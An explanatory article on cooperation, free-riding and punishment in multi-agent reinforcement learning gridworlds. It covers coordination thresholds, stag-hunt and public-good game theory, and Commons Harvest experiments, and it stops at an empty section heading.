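# Tasks that need several agents: cooperation, punishment and free-riding in multi-agent reinforcement learning

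## Learning agents and tasks that no agent can do alone

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Researchers use it to train teams and to study how cooperation and conflict arise among agents that each pursue their own reward. Much of the work on cooperation uses gridworlds, which are small simulated maps where agents move square by square, gather food and, in many cases, fire a beam that knocks another agent out of play for a while.

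Some gridworlds contain a task that one agent cannot do alone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test environments from DeepMind, includes a room of apples that grow back only while other apples stand nearby. The room has two entrances, and one agent can guard only one of them. Once outsiders get in, each agent does best to eat the apples before the others can, until none are left to regrow. Two agents, one at each entrance, can keep everyone else out and keep eating the apples that grow back. A related environment has rooms that a single agent can defend. Comparing the two environments can show how the second entrance affects agents that learn only from the rewards they get.

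### How the agents learn

An agent in reinforcement learning observes some part of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes again. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. In current work, a neural network computes the policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. Discounting matters for joint tasks because agents often have to do the work long before they receive the reward.

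Leibo and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning, a common and fairly simple method. The agent keeps an estimate, for each action in each situation, of the total reward that will follow. After every step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted best estimate for the situation it is now in. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one, because it learns little about actions it never tries. The agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to a tenth during training.

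With several agents the setting becomes a Markov game: one world whose state keeps changing, in which all the agents act at once and each receives a reward of its own. One line of notation covers it:

s′ ~ T(s, a₁, a₂, …),  rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂, …)

Here s is the current state, a₁, a₂ and so on are the agents' actions, T gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and rᵢ is agent i's reward. Both T and rᵢ depend on every agent's action. Agent 1's reward for guarding a door therefore depends on what agent 2 is doing at the other door. Agent 1 may not see this, since agents in these games usually observe only a limited area around themselves.

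The reward functions determine the type of game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types. In cooperative games, all agents receive a shared reward, regardless of who did the work. In competitive games, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive games, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests only partly align. The apple room is a mixed-motive game because the two guards both gain from a closed room, but each eats its own apples.

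The simplest way to train such agents is to let each run a single-agent method on its own observations and rewards, and treat the others as part of the environment. Researchers call these agents independent learners. Part of their appeal is that each has to value only its own actions, rather than every joint action of the group. As the textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, N agents with m actions each have m to the power N joint actions. With eight actions each, two agents have 64 joint actions and five have 32,768.

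When several agents learn at the same time, the best behaviour for each can change as the others learn. For example, agent A may learn that guarding the west door is worthwhile while agent B mostly keeps to the east door. If B then finds that it eats more when it leaves its post, guarding the west door becomes worth much less, even though nothing in A's view of that door has changed. A's estimates are now wrong because they rest on B's old behaviour, and when A adjusts, the best behaviour for B shifts in turn. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same difficulty, explaining that an agent's estimates give the value of an action given whatever the other agents happened to do during training.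 Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy in a small enough world with fixed rules, but the proof does not carry over to a world where other agents are also learning.

Independent learning has still produced strong behaviour in some cooperative and competitive games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, especially with stabilising devices such as network parameters that all the agents share. Leibo and colleagues chose it because they wanted to describe how a given learning rule affects a society of agents, and they acknowledged that the agents do not reason about one another's learning. An independent learner therefore will not hold its door at a loss for a while so that its partner learns to hold the other.

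### How many agents a task needs, and who benefits

The coordination requirement of a task is the smallest number of agents, M out of the N present, that must act together for the task to succeed. In the apple room M is two, and Agapiou and colleagues' test scenarios put seven agents on the map. Other fields use different names for this number. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) calls it a threshold and gives as examples the number of predators needed to encircle a prey and the number of individuals needed to defend a common territory. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) calls it a quorum and describes quorums in humans, social insects and bacteria.

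An agent is pivotal when its contribution decides whether the task succeeds. If two doors must both be guarded, an agent guarding the west door is pivotal only when another agent guards the east door. Otherwise its effort is wasted. Whether an agent gains by contributing depends largely on how often it can expect to be pivotal and how much it gives up to contribute.

Real environments often don't fit the definition exactly. In Coop Mining, also from Agapiou and colleagues, a lump of gold ore needs exactly two miners within three time steps, and the attempt fails if a third joins in, so the task has a maximum number of agents as well as a minimum. Clean Up, a much-studied game about a polluted water supply, has no sharp threshold. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth of apples in a separate field, until at high levels none grow. In the seven-agent version in *Scalable Evaluation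 of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a single cleaner cannot keep growth high and two at a time are usually the most efficient number, so the requirement could be described as roughly two agents in seven.

Coop Mining and Clean Up differ more importantly in who gets the benefit. In Coop Mining, each of the two agents that mine a piece of gold gets a reward of 8, and the other agents get nothing. In Clean Up, clean water makes apples grow for all seven agents, including those that never went near the river. Free-riding means taking a share of a benefit that others produce while contributing little or nothing to it, as when an agent in Clean Up stays in the apple field the whole time and eats. It is possible only in tasks like Clean Up, because an agent in Coop Mining that doesn't help mine the gold gets no reward from it.

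Even when everyone benefits from a task, an agent can free-ride successfully only if the task needs fewer agents than are available. If it needs all of them (M = N), an agent that stays away makes the task fail and loses its own share of the benefit. If two cleaners are enough for a group of seven, five agents could idle without much loss to the group, but every agent would do better idling than being one of the two who clean.

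Some tasks fall between the two kinds. In Wolfpack, a hunting game that Leibo and colleagues introduced, one wolf captures the prey by touching it, and a partner within a set distance also collects the team reward. A wolf can therefore earn the reward by standing nearby, which leaves a little room for idling. The apple room is mixed in another way. Defending it benefits both agents inside, whichever one is guarding at the time. Agents outside get nothing from the defence because it works by exclusion, which means keeping others away from a resource by force or by blocking access.

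### Stag hunts, public goods and the ways they fail

The stag hunt is a standard model in game theory of a joint task that rewards only its participants. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can hunt a hare alone. In the typical payoffs given by Leibo and colleagues, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than half the time. Coop Mining is a stag hunt on a map. Gold corresponds to the stag, and iron ore, which one agent can mine alone for a reward of 1, corresponds to the hare.

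A combination of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The stag hunt has two obvious equilibria. Either both hunters go after the stag or both go after hares, and in each case neither gains by switching alone. Both hunters do worse when they hunt hares, but this is still an equilibrium, so learning agents may end up there.

A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not help to produce it. The clean water in Clean Up is an example. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) explain that as long as some agents clean, any one agent earns more by staying in the apple field, but if all of them stay there, nobody gets any reward.

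Both patterns can appear in a sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in which self-interest conflicts with the group's interest and cooperating or defecting takes a whole series of actions. In Clean Up, for example, cooperating means walking to the river and cleaning it repeatedly during an episode. For N players, Hughes and colleagues set three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect. A cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Finally, an individual must do better by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (known as fear), when many others do (known as greed), or in both cases. These terms refer to inequalities between payoffs and imply no emotion. The stag hunt has fear without greed. The prisoner's dilemma has both, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

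Researchers have to measure whether a particular gridworld meets these conditions, because nobody can write down the payoffs of a thousand-step game by hand. Hughes and colleagues did this for Clean Up by taking away some agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride, and giving the others a small group reward so that they would cooperate. They then plotted what a cooperator and a free-rider earned for each number of other cooperators. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledged, cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the method depends on where researchers set the cut-offs for counting a policy as cooperative.

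Fear and greed tend to hinder cooperation at different stages of learning. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, describes these stages with two terms from the sociologists Marwell and Oliver, the start-up problem and the free-rider problem. Early in training, hardly any agents work consistently, and one that does gets little for it. The start-up problem is that nobody contributes because each agent expects too few others to do so, as when a lone miner passes over the gold because no one else has been mining it. (An independent learner "expects" this only in the sense that past failures have left it with low estimates.) Later, when most agents are contributing, the free-rider problem takes over, because an idle agent can now live off the others' work.

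*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) reports an experiment that separates free-riding from the start-up problem. Its agents eat and replant berries of five colours. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates the field, but replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. When the field began in mixed colours, the agents never made it uniform, although that would have been best for all of them. They were free-riding, because once the leading colour covered about 58 percent of the berries, further planting no longer benefited the individual who did it. The start-up problem appeared in a comparison between a single group and rival groups, which first had to settle on a colour.

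Many of these environments let agents punish one another, typically with the beam, and a free-rider that is hit often enough may get less reward than a contributor. But punishing takes effort and may invite retaliation, so agents can free-ride on punishment too, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains. A second-order free-rider contributes to the task but leaves the punishing to others, like an agent in Clean Up that does its share of cleaning but never zaps idlers. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the result in evolving populations. Cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually displace them, and when too few punishers remain, ordinary free-riders can exploit the cooperators again. Learning agents do not reproduce, but the same difference in reward can teach them to stop punishing.

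There are four main views on how learning agents behave when a task requires coordination. The first is that they cooperate, because an agent that cannot succeed alone serves its own interest by joining in. The second is that they settle for what they can do alone, because chance successes at the joint task are too rare to learn from. The third, which starts from public goods, is that free-riding persists wherever a task needs fewer agents than are present. The fourth is that agents keep up the joint work only where others punish idling.

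## How the number of agents needed changes what pays

The four views disagree about what agents will learn, but they all depend on when an agent earns more by contributing than by staying away. A short calculation can answer this when the task needs a minimum number of contributors. Suppose there are N agents, and the task succeeds if at least M of them contribute. Success gives every agent a benefit b, whether or not it helped. Each contributor gives up c, which is smaller than b, even if the task fails. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed this game, and much of the later theory builds on it.

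In Clean Up, c would be roughly the number of apples an agent misses while it is at the river, and b the number of extra apples it later eats because the water is clean. Apples that other agents eat don't count towards b, since an independent learner gets no reward for them.

### When contributing pays

Suppose K of the other N−1 agents contribute. If K is less than M−1, the task fails whatever this agent does, and contributing only costs it c. If K is M or more, the task succeeds anyway, and contributing again only costs it c. The agent is pivotal only when K is exactly M−1. Its contribution then turns failure into success, and it gains b − c. On average:

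gain from contributing = b × P(K = M−1) − c

Contributing therefore pays when P(K = M−1), the chance of being pivotal, exceeds c/b. If each of the other agents contributes with probability p, independently of the rest, that chance is

P(K = M−1) = C(N−1, M−1) × p^(M−1) × (1−p)^(N−M)

where C(N−1, M−1) is the number of ways to pick M−1 agents out of N−1.

With five agents, b = 4 and c = 1, an agent does better to contribute only if the chance that its contribution decides the outcome exceeds 0.25. Suppose each of the other four contributes half the time. If the task needs all five agents, the chance that all four others contribute is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so the agent does better not to contribute. If the task needs three, the chance that exactly two of the other four contribute is 6 × 0.5⁴ = 0.375, so the agent does better to contribute.

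When partners contribute 90 percent of the time, the comparison reverses. An agent's chance of being pivotal is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, if the task needs all five agents, but only 0.05 if it needs three, because at least three of the others nearly always contribute.

The table gives the chance of being pivotal for each value of M, again with b = 4 and c = 1. The last column gives the range in which contributing raises an agent's expected payoff.

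| Agents needed (M of 5) | Others contribute 10% of the time | 50% | 90% | Contributing pays when each other agent contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | less than 29% of the time |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | under 0.01 | 8% to 50% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 29% to 71% |
| 4 | under 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 50% to 92% |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 | more than 71% |

The lower end of each range measures the start-up problem and rises steadily with M. At M = 5, an agent gains by contributing only if its partners contribute more than 71 percent of the time. The upper end is where free-riding begins to pay, and M = 5 has none because the task fails if any agent idles. At M = 3, the group starts cooperating much more easily, but an agent earns more by idling once the others contribute more than 71 percent of the time. M = 4, where the task can spare one agent, is closer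 to M = 5, since free-riding doesn't pay until the others contribute more than 92 percent of the time.

These limits also show where a group is likely to drift if its members gradually do more of whatever pays. Start five agents at 50 percent. If the task needs all five, contributing loses money at that level, the agents do less of it, and the group slides to zero. If the task needs three, contributing pays and the rate rises until it reaches 71 percent, where working and idling earn the same. The task then succeeds about 86 percent of the time. Start the same group at 20 percent and it slides to zero in both cases. (Agents exploring a large map at random may complete their part of a joint task far less than 20 percent of the time, which makes the lower limit matter a good deal.)

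The formula with p assumes that the others act independently, but agents that have learned together may not. Suppose the four others each contribute half the time, but always together. In a task that needs all five agents, the fifth is then pivotal half the time instead of 6 percent of the time, and contributing is worthwhile. In a task that needs three, it is never pivotal, because either none of the others contribute or all four do. For contributing to be worthwhile, the chance of being pivotal must still exceed c/b, but that chance depends on whether the others act together, so their average contribution rate can be a poor guide to what an agent should do.

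### Who works and who idles in equilibrium

In a pure equilibrium, each agent either contributes or does not, without randomising. This game's pure equilibria follow from the pivotality rule, because an agent keeps contributing only if it is pivotal and stays idle only if contributing would not make it pivotal.

| Agents needed | Who contributes | Who free-rides | Is it also an equilibrium if nobody contributes? |
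|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | exactly one agent | the other N−1 | no, because any agent gains by stepping in alone |
| M between 1 and N | exactly M agents | the other N−M | yes, because a lone contributor achieves nothing |
| M = N | every agent | nobody | yes, for the same reason |

Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium, but reaching it is difficult. With five agents and M = 3, ten trios could do the work. Every agent would prefer a trio that doesn't include it, because a member of the working trio earns 3 and an idler earns 4.

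*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) gave the case M = 1 its name. One volunteer is enough, everyone loses if nobody acts, and each agent would rather someone else did it. Diekmann connected this to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological finding that bystanders may each leave it to others to help. There is no start-up problem in the sense used here, since an agent that sees nobody contributing gains by acting. The group can still fail because each agent has to decide without knowing whether another will act.

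If nothing marks out one agent as the volunteer, the natural equilibrium to examine is the symmetric one, in which all agents volunteer with the same probability. For b = 4 and c = 1, five agents each volunteer about 29 percent of the time, and nobody volunteers in about 18 percent of cases. With two agents the failure rate is 6 percent, and in very large groups it approaches 25 percent. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that failure still becomes more likely as the group grows when several agents offer but only one has to do the work and lose c. In Diekmann's game, randomising earns each agent an average of b − c, here 3, which is no more than it could guarantee itself by always volunteering.

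People do not follow this pattern closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once, in groups of three to about a hundred. Individual willingness to volunteer did not simply fall as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups. The symmetric equilibrium therefore describes the incentives better than it predicts behaviour.

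Another reason for caution with learning agents is that they may settle into different roles. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, considered only symmetric equilibria because they assumed that members cannot sort themselves into roles. They noted that this assumption fails when members meet repeatedly and can respond to what others did before. Agents in a gridworld do meet repeatedly, and they also start in different places. An agent that starts near the river may learn to clean while one that starts among the apples learns to eat, so the group ends up with fixed workers and fixed idlers.

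Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied a version in which contributors get their money back if the task fails, so they lose nothing by trying. When the task needs all five agents, contributing is then worthwhile at any level of reliability above zero. When it needs three, the lower limit of 29 percent disappears, but the group still settles at about 73 percent, compared with 71 percent without refunds. Refunds therefore deal with the start-up problem but do very little about free-riding. They are also hard to arrange for physical work, because an organiser can't give back the steps an agent used walking to the river.

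### When only those who take part get paid

In a stag hunt, an agent that stays away gets no share of the stag. Ilami and Heydari (2026) gave language-model agents several games, including a demanding stag hunt, in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten agents each choose stag or hare. An agent that chooses hare always gets 12. An agent that chooses stag gets 20 if all ten choose stag, and 0 otherwise.

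If each of the other nine chooses stag with probability q, the hunt succeeds for an agent that joins with probability q⁹. Joining is therefore the better choice when 20 × q⁹ > 12, or q⁹ > 0.6, which requires each of the others to choose stag about 94.5 percent of the time. If each does so only 90 percent of the time, all nine turn up together just 39 percent of the time, and choosing stag earns an average of under 8, compared with a certain 12 for not joining.

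For other thresholds, the sum has to count every case in which enough others turn up. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, give the general rule. Let S be the chance that at least M−1 of the others choose stag. An agent should choose stag when

(payoff if the hunt succeeds) × S + (payoff if it fails) × (1 − S) ≥ payoff from hare

In the game with ten hunters, this again requires S to be at least 0.6. The reliability needed from each partner drops quickly as M falls.

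| Hunters needed out of ten | How often each other hunter must choose stag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% |
| 9 | 85% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 2 | 10% |

Changing the payoffs has less effect than one might expect, because the rule takes the ninth root of the payoff ratio, which shrinks large differences. With all ten hunters still needed, doubling the stag to 40 lowers the figure only to 87.5 percent, a smaller drop than letting one hunter stay at home produces. Cutting the hare from 12 to 2, so that the stag is worth ten times as much as the hare, still leaves the figure at 77 percent. Raising the hare to 18 pushes it up to almost 99 percent, and giving 6 to hunters who fail lowers it to 91 percent.

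In a stag hunt, a hunter needs *at least* M−1 others to join, whereas a contributor to a public good gains only if *exactly* M−1 others contribute. More reliable partners therefore always make joining the hunt more attractive, provided that extra hunters neither spoil it nor reduce anyone's share. In Coop Mining, a third miner makes the attempt fail, so a miner needs exactly one partner.

The two kinds of task differ in whether the group can exclude non-contributors. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, note that if a group can keep non-contributors from using a public good, the problem becomes a stag hunt for the payoffs of interest. Exclusion removes the reward for free-riding but doesn't solve the start-up problem.

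### Two equilibria, and what favours each

When M is at least two and only participants are paid, a larger stag hunt has the same two pure equilibria as the two-player game, all stag or all hare. A mixture doesn't last, because hare hunters do better to join the stag hunters if the stag hunt is succeeding, and stag hunters do better to switch to hare if it is failing. Van Damme and Carlsson proved this for any version in which the payoff from the risky option rises with the number who choose it. They also showed that both equilibria are strict, meaning that any agent that switches alone is worse off. The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria therefore rule out neither.

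Game theorists compare such equilibria in two ways. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives everyone more than the other one does, and here that is the stag equilibrium. Risk dominance depends on how much an agent loses if it is wrong about what the others will do. With two hunters, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where an agent loses more by being the only one to switch. If hunting stag together gives each agent 20 and hunting hares gives 12, an agent that leaves a successful stag hunt loses 8, while one that hunts stag when its partner hunts hares loses 12. The hare equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant.

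With two players, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher average payoff when the partner is equally likely to choose either. Hunting stag pays 10 on average and hunting hare pays 12. In the two-player stag hunt described earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player loses the same amount by deviating alone from either equilibrium, so neither risk-dominates the other.

Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show why people may choose the safe option. A player who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both would gain if both accepted, but van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to hesitate even after talking it over. Hesitating is reasonable because accepting loses money on average unless the other person is at least 90 percent likely to accept. They add that people in laboratory games of this kind often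 fail to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

With more than two players, the definition of risk dominance needs an assumption about what each player expects from the others. Harsanyi and Selten, whose theory van Damme and Carlsson examine, assume at first that players know the group will end up at one of two equilibria but not which one. Each player assigns some probability to the others all playing safe, and an outside observer treats every value of that probability as equally likely. If the safe option is worth a fraction x of the successful risky one, the observer expects each player to take the risk with probability 1 − x. The risky equilibrium is risk-dominant if taking the risk is the best reply to others who each take it with that probability.

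In the game with ten hunters, x is 12/20, or 0.6, so each hunter assumes that each of the others has a 40 percent chance of choosing stag. The chance that all nine do so is about 1 in 4,000, so hare is easily risk-dominant. The hare would have to be worth less than about 3.5 for stag to be risk-dominant, compared with less than 10 in a game with two hunters. Van Damme and Carlsson show that if the hunt still needs everyone, hare becomes risk-dominant at any positive value once the group is large enough. Lowering M to four or fewer makes stag risk-dominant in the ten-hunter game with payoffs of 20 and 12.

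Risk dominance has some independent support as a prediction. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studied players who each see the payoffs with a small error. In games with two players and two options, ruling out the choices such players could not reasonably make leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium, however small the error. But Carlsson and van Damme's stag-hunt paper found that with more than two players, this approach and Harsanyi and Selten's rule generally select different equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten also ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew the justification was questionable. So there is no agreed theory of which equilibrium a group will reach when a task needs many agents. There is still fairly good reason to expect the group to have trouble cooperating when the task needs nearly everyone and the solo option has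 a high payoff.

### Group size and evolutionary models

Adding agents while M stays the same has opposite effects in the two kinds of task. Where only participants are rewarded, it helps cooperation. With stag at 20, hare at 12 and three hunters needed, hunting stag is worthwhile in a group of five only if each partner is at least 44 percent likely to join. In a group of ten, the threshold falls to 21 percent. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, reach a similar conclusion for players who don't know exactly how many others there are. If each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the expected group size, a single equilibrium remains, in which players take the risk only when they expect a large enough group.

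Nöldeke and Peña proved that when everyone benefits from success, each added agent lowers both the chance of success and the average payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium. With M = 3 contributors needed, a benefit of b = 4 and a cost of c = 1, the group succeeds about 86 percent of the time with five agents, 66 percent with ten, and close to 49 percent when the group is very large. In one of their examples, with six contributors needed and a cost one fifth of the benefit, a group of more than 22 cannot sustain any contribution. If the cost is low enough, the total work done by a large group can rise as it grows, even though it succeeds less often.

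Evolutionary models replace the reasoning player with a population in which behaviour with a higher payoff becomes more common. They are closer to trial-and-error learning, although real learners also explore and make mistakes. In the model De Jaegher uses, individuals from a very large population meet in random groups, and the share of cooperators grows whenever cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting. The same pivotality rule determines whether the share rises or falls, so the limits in the first table reappear, the lower as a tipping point and the upper as the share at which the population settles.

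De Jaegher's main result is that raising the threshold can make cooperation possible where it wasn't before. For each M, the chance of being pivotal is highest when a share (M−1)/(N−1) of the population cooperates. In groups of five, that maximum is 1 for M = 1 and M = 5, 0.42 for M = 2 and M = 4, and 0.375 for M = 3. If the cost rises to 40 percent of the benefit, cooperation can no longer survive at M = 3, whatever share of cooperators the population starts with, but it can at M = 2 or M = 4. At half the benefit, it can survive only at M = 1 and M = 5.

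De Jaegher connects this to the idea, going back at least to Kropotkin, that harsh conditions encourage cooperation. If prey is larger and takes more hunters to catch, each hunter's help may be more likely to decide whether the hunt succeeds.

Cooperation may never start even where it could survive. At M = 5 and a cost of half the benefit, more than 84 percent of the population must already cooperate before cooperation spreads. De Jaegher uses the range of starting points that lead to cooperation to measure how likely it is to evolve, and at M = N that range shrinks as groups grow. The effect is therefore strongest in small groups. When the cost is only just low enough for cooperation at an intermediate threshold, a small disturbance can also tip the population into universal defection, and another small disturbance will not reverse this.

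*Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) models a benefit that keeps growing as more individuals contribute beyond the threshold. For example, among lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia, two are too few for a cooperative hunt, three can succeed and four do better. Although the model is called a stag hunt, non-contributors share in the benefit, so it is a public good in the sense used here. The total contribution is multiplied by F and divided equally among the group's N members. If F is larger than N, each contribution beyond the threshold returns more to the contributor than they put in. Individuals then gain nothing by free-riding, and a population that gets past the tipping point goes on to full cooperation. With a smaller F, the population can settle at a mixture of contributors and free-riders, and if F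 is smaller still, contributing disappears.

They also found that small populations can behave very differently. If the whole population forms one group, contributors always do worse than free-riders, however large F is, because everyone gets the same benefit but only contributors give anything up. Evolution then favours free-riders, since it selects for doing better than others. Independent learners do not face this problem in the same form, because each adjusts to its own reward. A learner that gains 3 by contributing will tend to keep contributing even when a teammate gains 4. The result would matter for a training method that copies whichever agents score highest within a group.

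These results make the strong assumption that individuals mix at random. De Jaegher cites simulations in which individuals interact only with their neighbours on a network, and the threshold has the opposite effect. Cooperation is most common at intermediate thresholds, apparently because cooperators there gain most from having other cooperators nearby.

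## A resource that takes two agents to defend

The apple room with two entrances is one of three environments called Commons Harvest. One version has no walls, one has rooms that a single guard can defend, and one has rooms that need two guards. Researchers have run several learning methods on all three, so comparing the results is close to a direct test of the effect of needing a second guard. The second guard also needs apples, which complicates the comparison.

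### How the apples grow back

In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The apple may then grow back, with a probability at each step that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of growing back per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
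| one | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| none | 0 | never |

Suppose a patch is a cross of five squares, so that each square is within range of the other four. If an agent always leaves three apples and eats any others that appear, the two empty squares refill at the fastest rate and the agent collects about 50 apples in 1,000 steps. If it leaves only two, it collects about 15, and if it leaves one, about 4. If it eats every apple, it gets at most five and none grow back for the rest of the episode.

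An agent alone with the patch has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over. An agent in a group is under the same pressure to eat before the others do as agents in an unguarded apple room.

The three versions differ in how easily agents can keep others away from the apples. In Commons Harvest: Open, any agent can walk to any patch. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples are in rooms with one entrance each, and an agent standing inside can zap anyone who comes down the corridor. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to defend.

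The 2021 Melting Pot suite put sixteen agents on these maps, and they had to reach the rooms before they could defend them. The 2022 suite has seven agents, two of which start inside the apple-growing area in Partnership. An agent that is zapped out always reappears outside.

### What the two guards need from each other

Agapiou and colleagues describe Partnership as a test of two kinds of trust. Each agent has to rely on its partner to defend the other entrance and to leave enough apples for the patches to regrow. An agent can't easily check on either, because it sees nine rows ahead, five columns to each side and only one row behind. A guard facing its corridor has its back to the apples and probably to its partner.

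Guarding and restraint have different incentives. While one agent guards its door, the defense depends on the other, so an agent that leaves its door to eat puts its own food supply at risk. Short absences may still go unpunished, since outsiders don't arrive at every step, and between arrivals the partner's guarding protects the apples that the absent guard is eating. Guarding is close to a stag hunt, except that an agent can sometimes leave its post without losing food.

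Restraint is easier to exploit. When one agent leaves an apple uneaten, both agents benefit from the faster regrowth, but an agent that eats the apple gets the whole reward and bears only part of the loss. Guarding both doors perfectly does not prevent this.

In the five-square patch, two agents that leave three apples uneaten and share the rest get about 25 each in 1,000 steps, far more than either could get by stripping the patch. But at the usual discount factor of 0.99 per step, half of the patch's future yield is worth about 2.5 apples now, while eating the three remaining apples is worth almost 3. A sole owner would value the whole future yield at about 5 apples and leave the three uneaten. So on a patch this small, an agent that would preserve the apples if it owned them does better to eat them if it has to share. Larger patches can make restraint worthwhile for a pair too, because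 more empty squares refill for each apple left uneaten.

Partnership's second entrance means that the task needs another guard and that there are two owners instead of one. Any comparison with Closed has to consider both changes, since either could make agents do worse.

### Exclusion and what it costs

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) introduced the game to multi-agent reinforcement learning in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They adapted it from laboratory experiments in which people moved figures around a screen to collect resources and could pay a fee to fine one another. They replaced the fine with a beam that removes an agent from play for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the agent that was hit can't eat while it is out of play, and the one that fired has spent time aiming that it could have spent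 eating.

The agents learned independently, using Q-learning with neural networks. Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of the group's state, because individual agents' rewards give little information about it.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards |
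| Sustainability | average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | average number of agents in play, rather than in time-out, at each step |

Equality is 1 when all agents eat the same amount and 1/12 when one agent out of twelve eats everything. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect apples. In a 1,000-step episode, it is 500 if they eat steadily throughout and about 250 if the apples run out halfway through.

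A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without destroying its patches. A group on a large open map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and ate the apples they found, and apples stayed plentiful. They also learned not to use the beam, which brought them no benefit yet. In the second, they became so good at finding apples that they wiped out the supply in every episode. At the worst point, each episode yielded less than half as many apples as when the agents acted at random.

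Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes, when agents discovered that they could zap a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. Zapping spread, peace fell, and efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their starting levels. Perolat and colleagues explain that agents in time-out can't eat, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. The group recovered largely because zapping removed agents from play, rather than because they learned restraint. Harvesting was much less sustainable when the researchers disabled the beam.

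To study exclusion directly, Perolat and colleagues ran groups of twelve agents in which only one could fire. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, kept its apples growing and ate more than they did, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. The experiment is good evidence that an agent able to exclude others will also learn to conserve. It is weaker evidence about how a group arrives at exclusion, because none of the other agents could fire back.

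In a further experiment, all the agents could fire, and the maps had walled regions. Inequality was greater where the regions were easier to defend. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time, and on a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. On another map, the walls had more gaps, so regions were harder for an agent to protect, and the first agent to learn to guard one gained no such advantage. That map is the closest forerunner of Partnership, but the experiment measured how evenly the agents ate, not whether any two of them guarded a region together.

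Exclusion harms the group as well as the agents left outside. Perolat and colleagues estimated how much agents earned depending on how many of them used the beam. By 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. Yet the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire.

Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their test scenarios, which they describe as if exclusion were the best solution. Agents could instead take turns harvesting, which might produce as many apples with less inequality. They had never seen agents learn this unprompted, and their scoring wouldn't reward it, because it averages over agents regardless of how the apples are distributed. If two of seven agents split all the apples equally, equality on Perolat and colleagues' measure would be 2/7, or about 0.29.

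### Building a partner that guards its door

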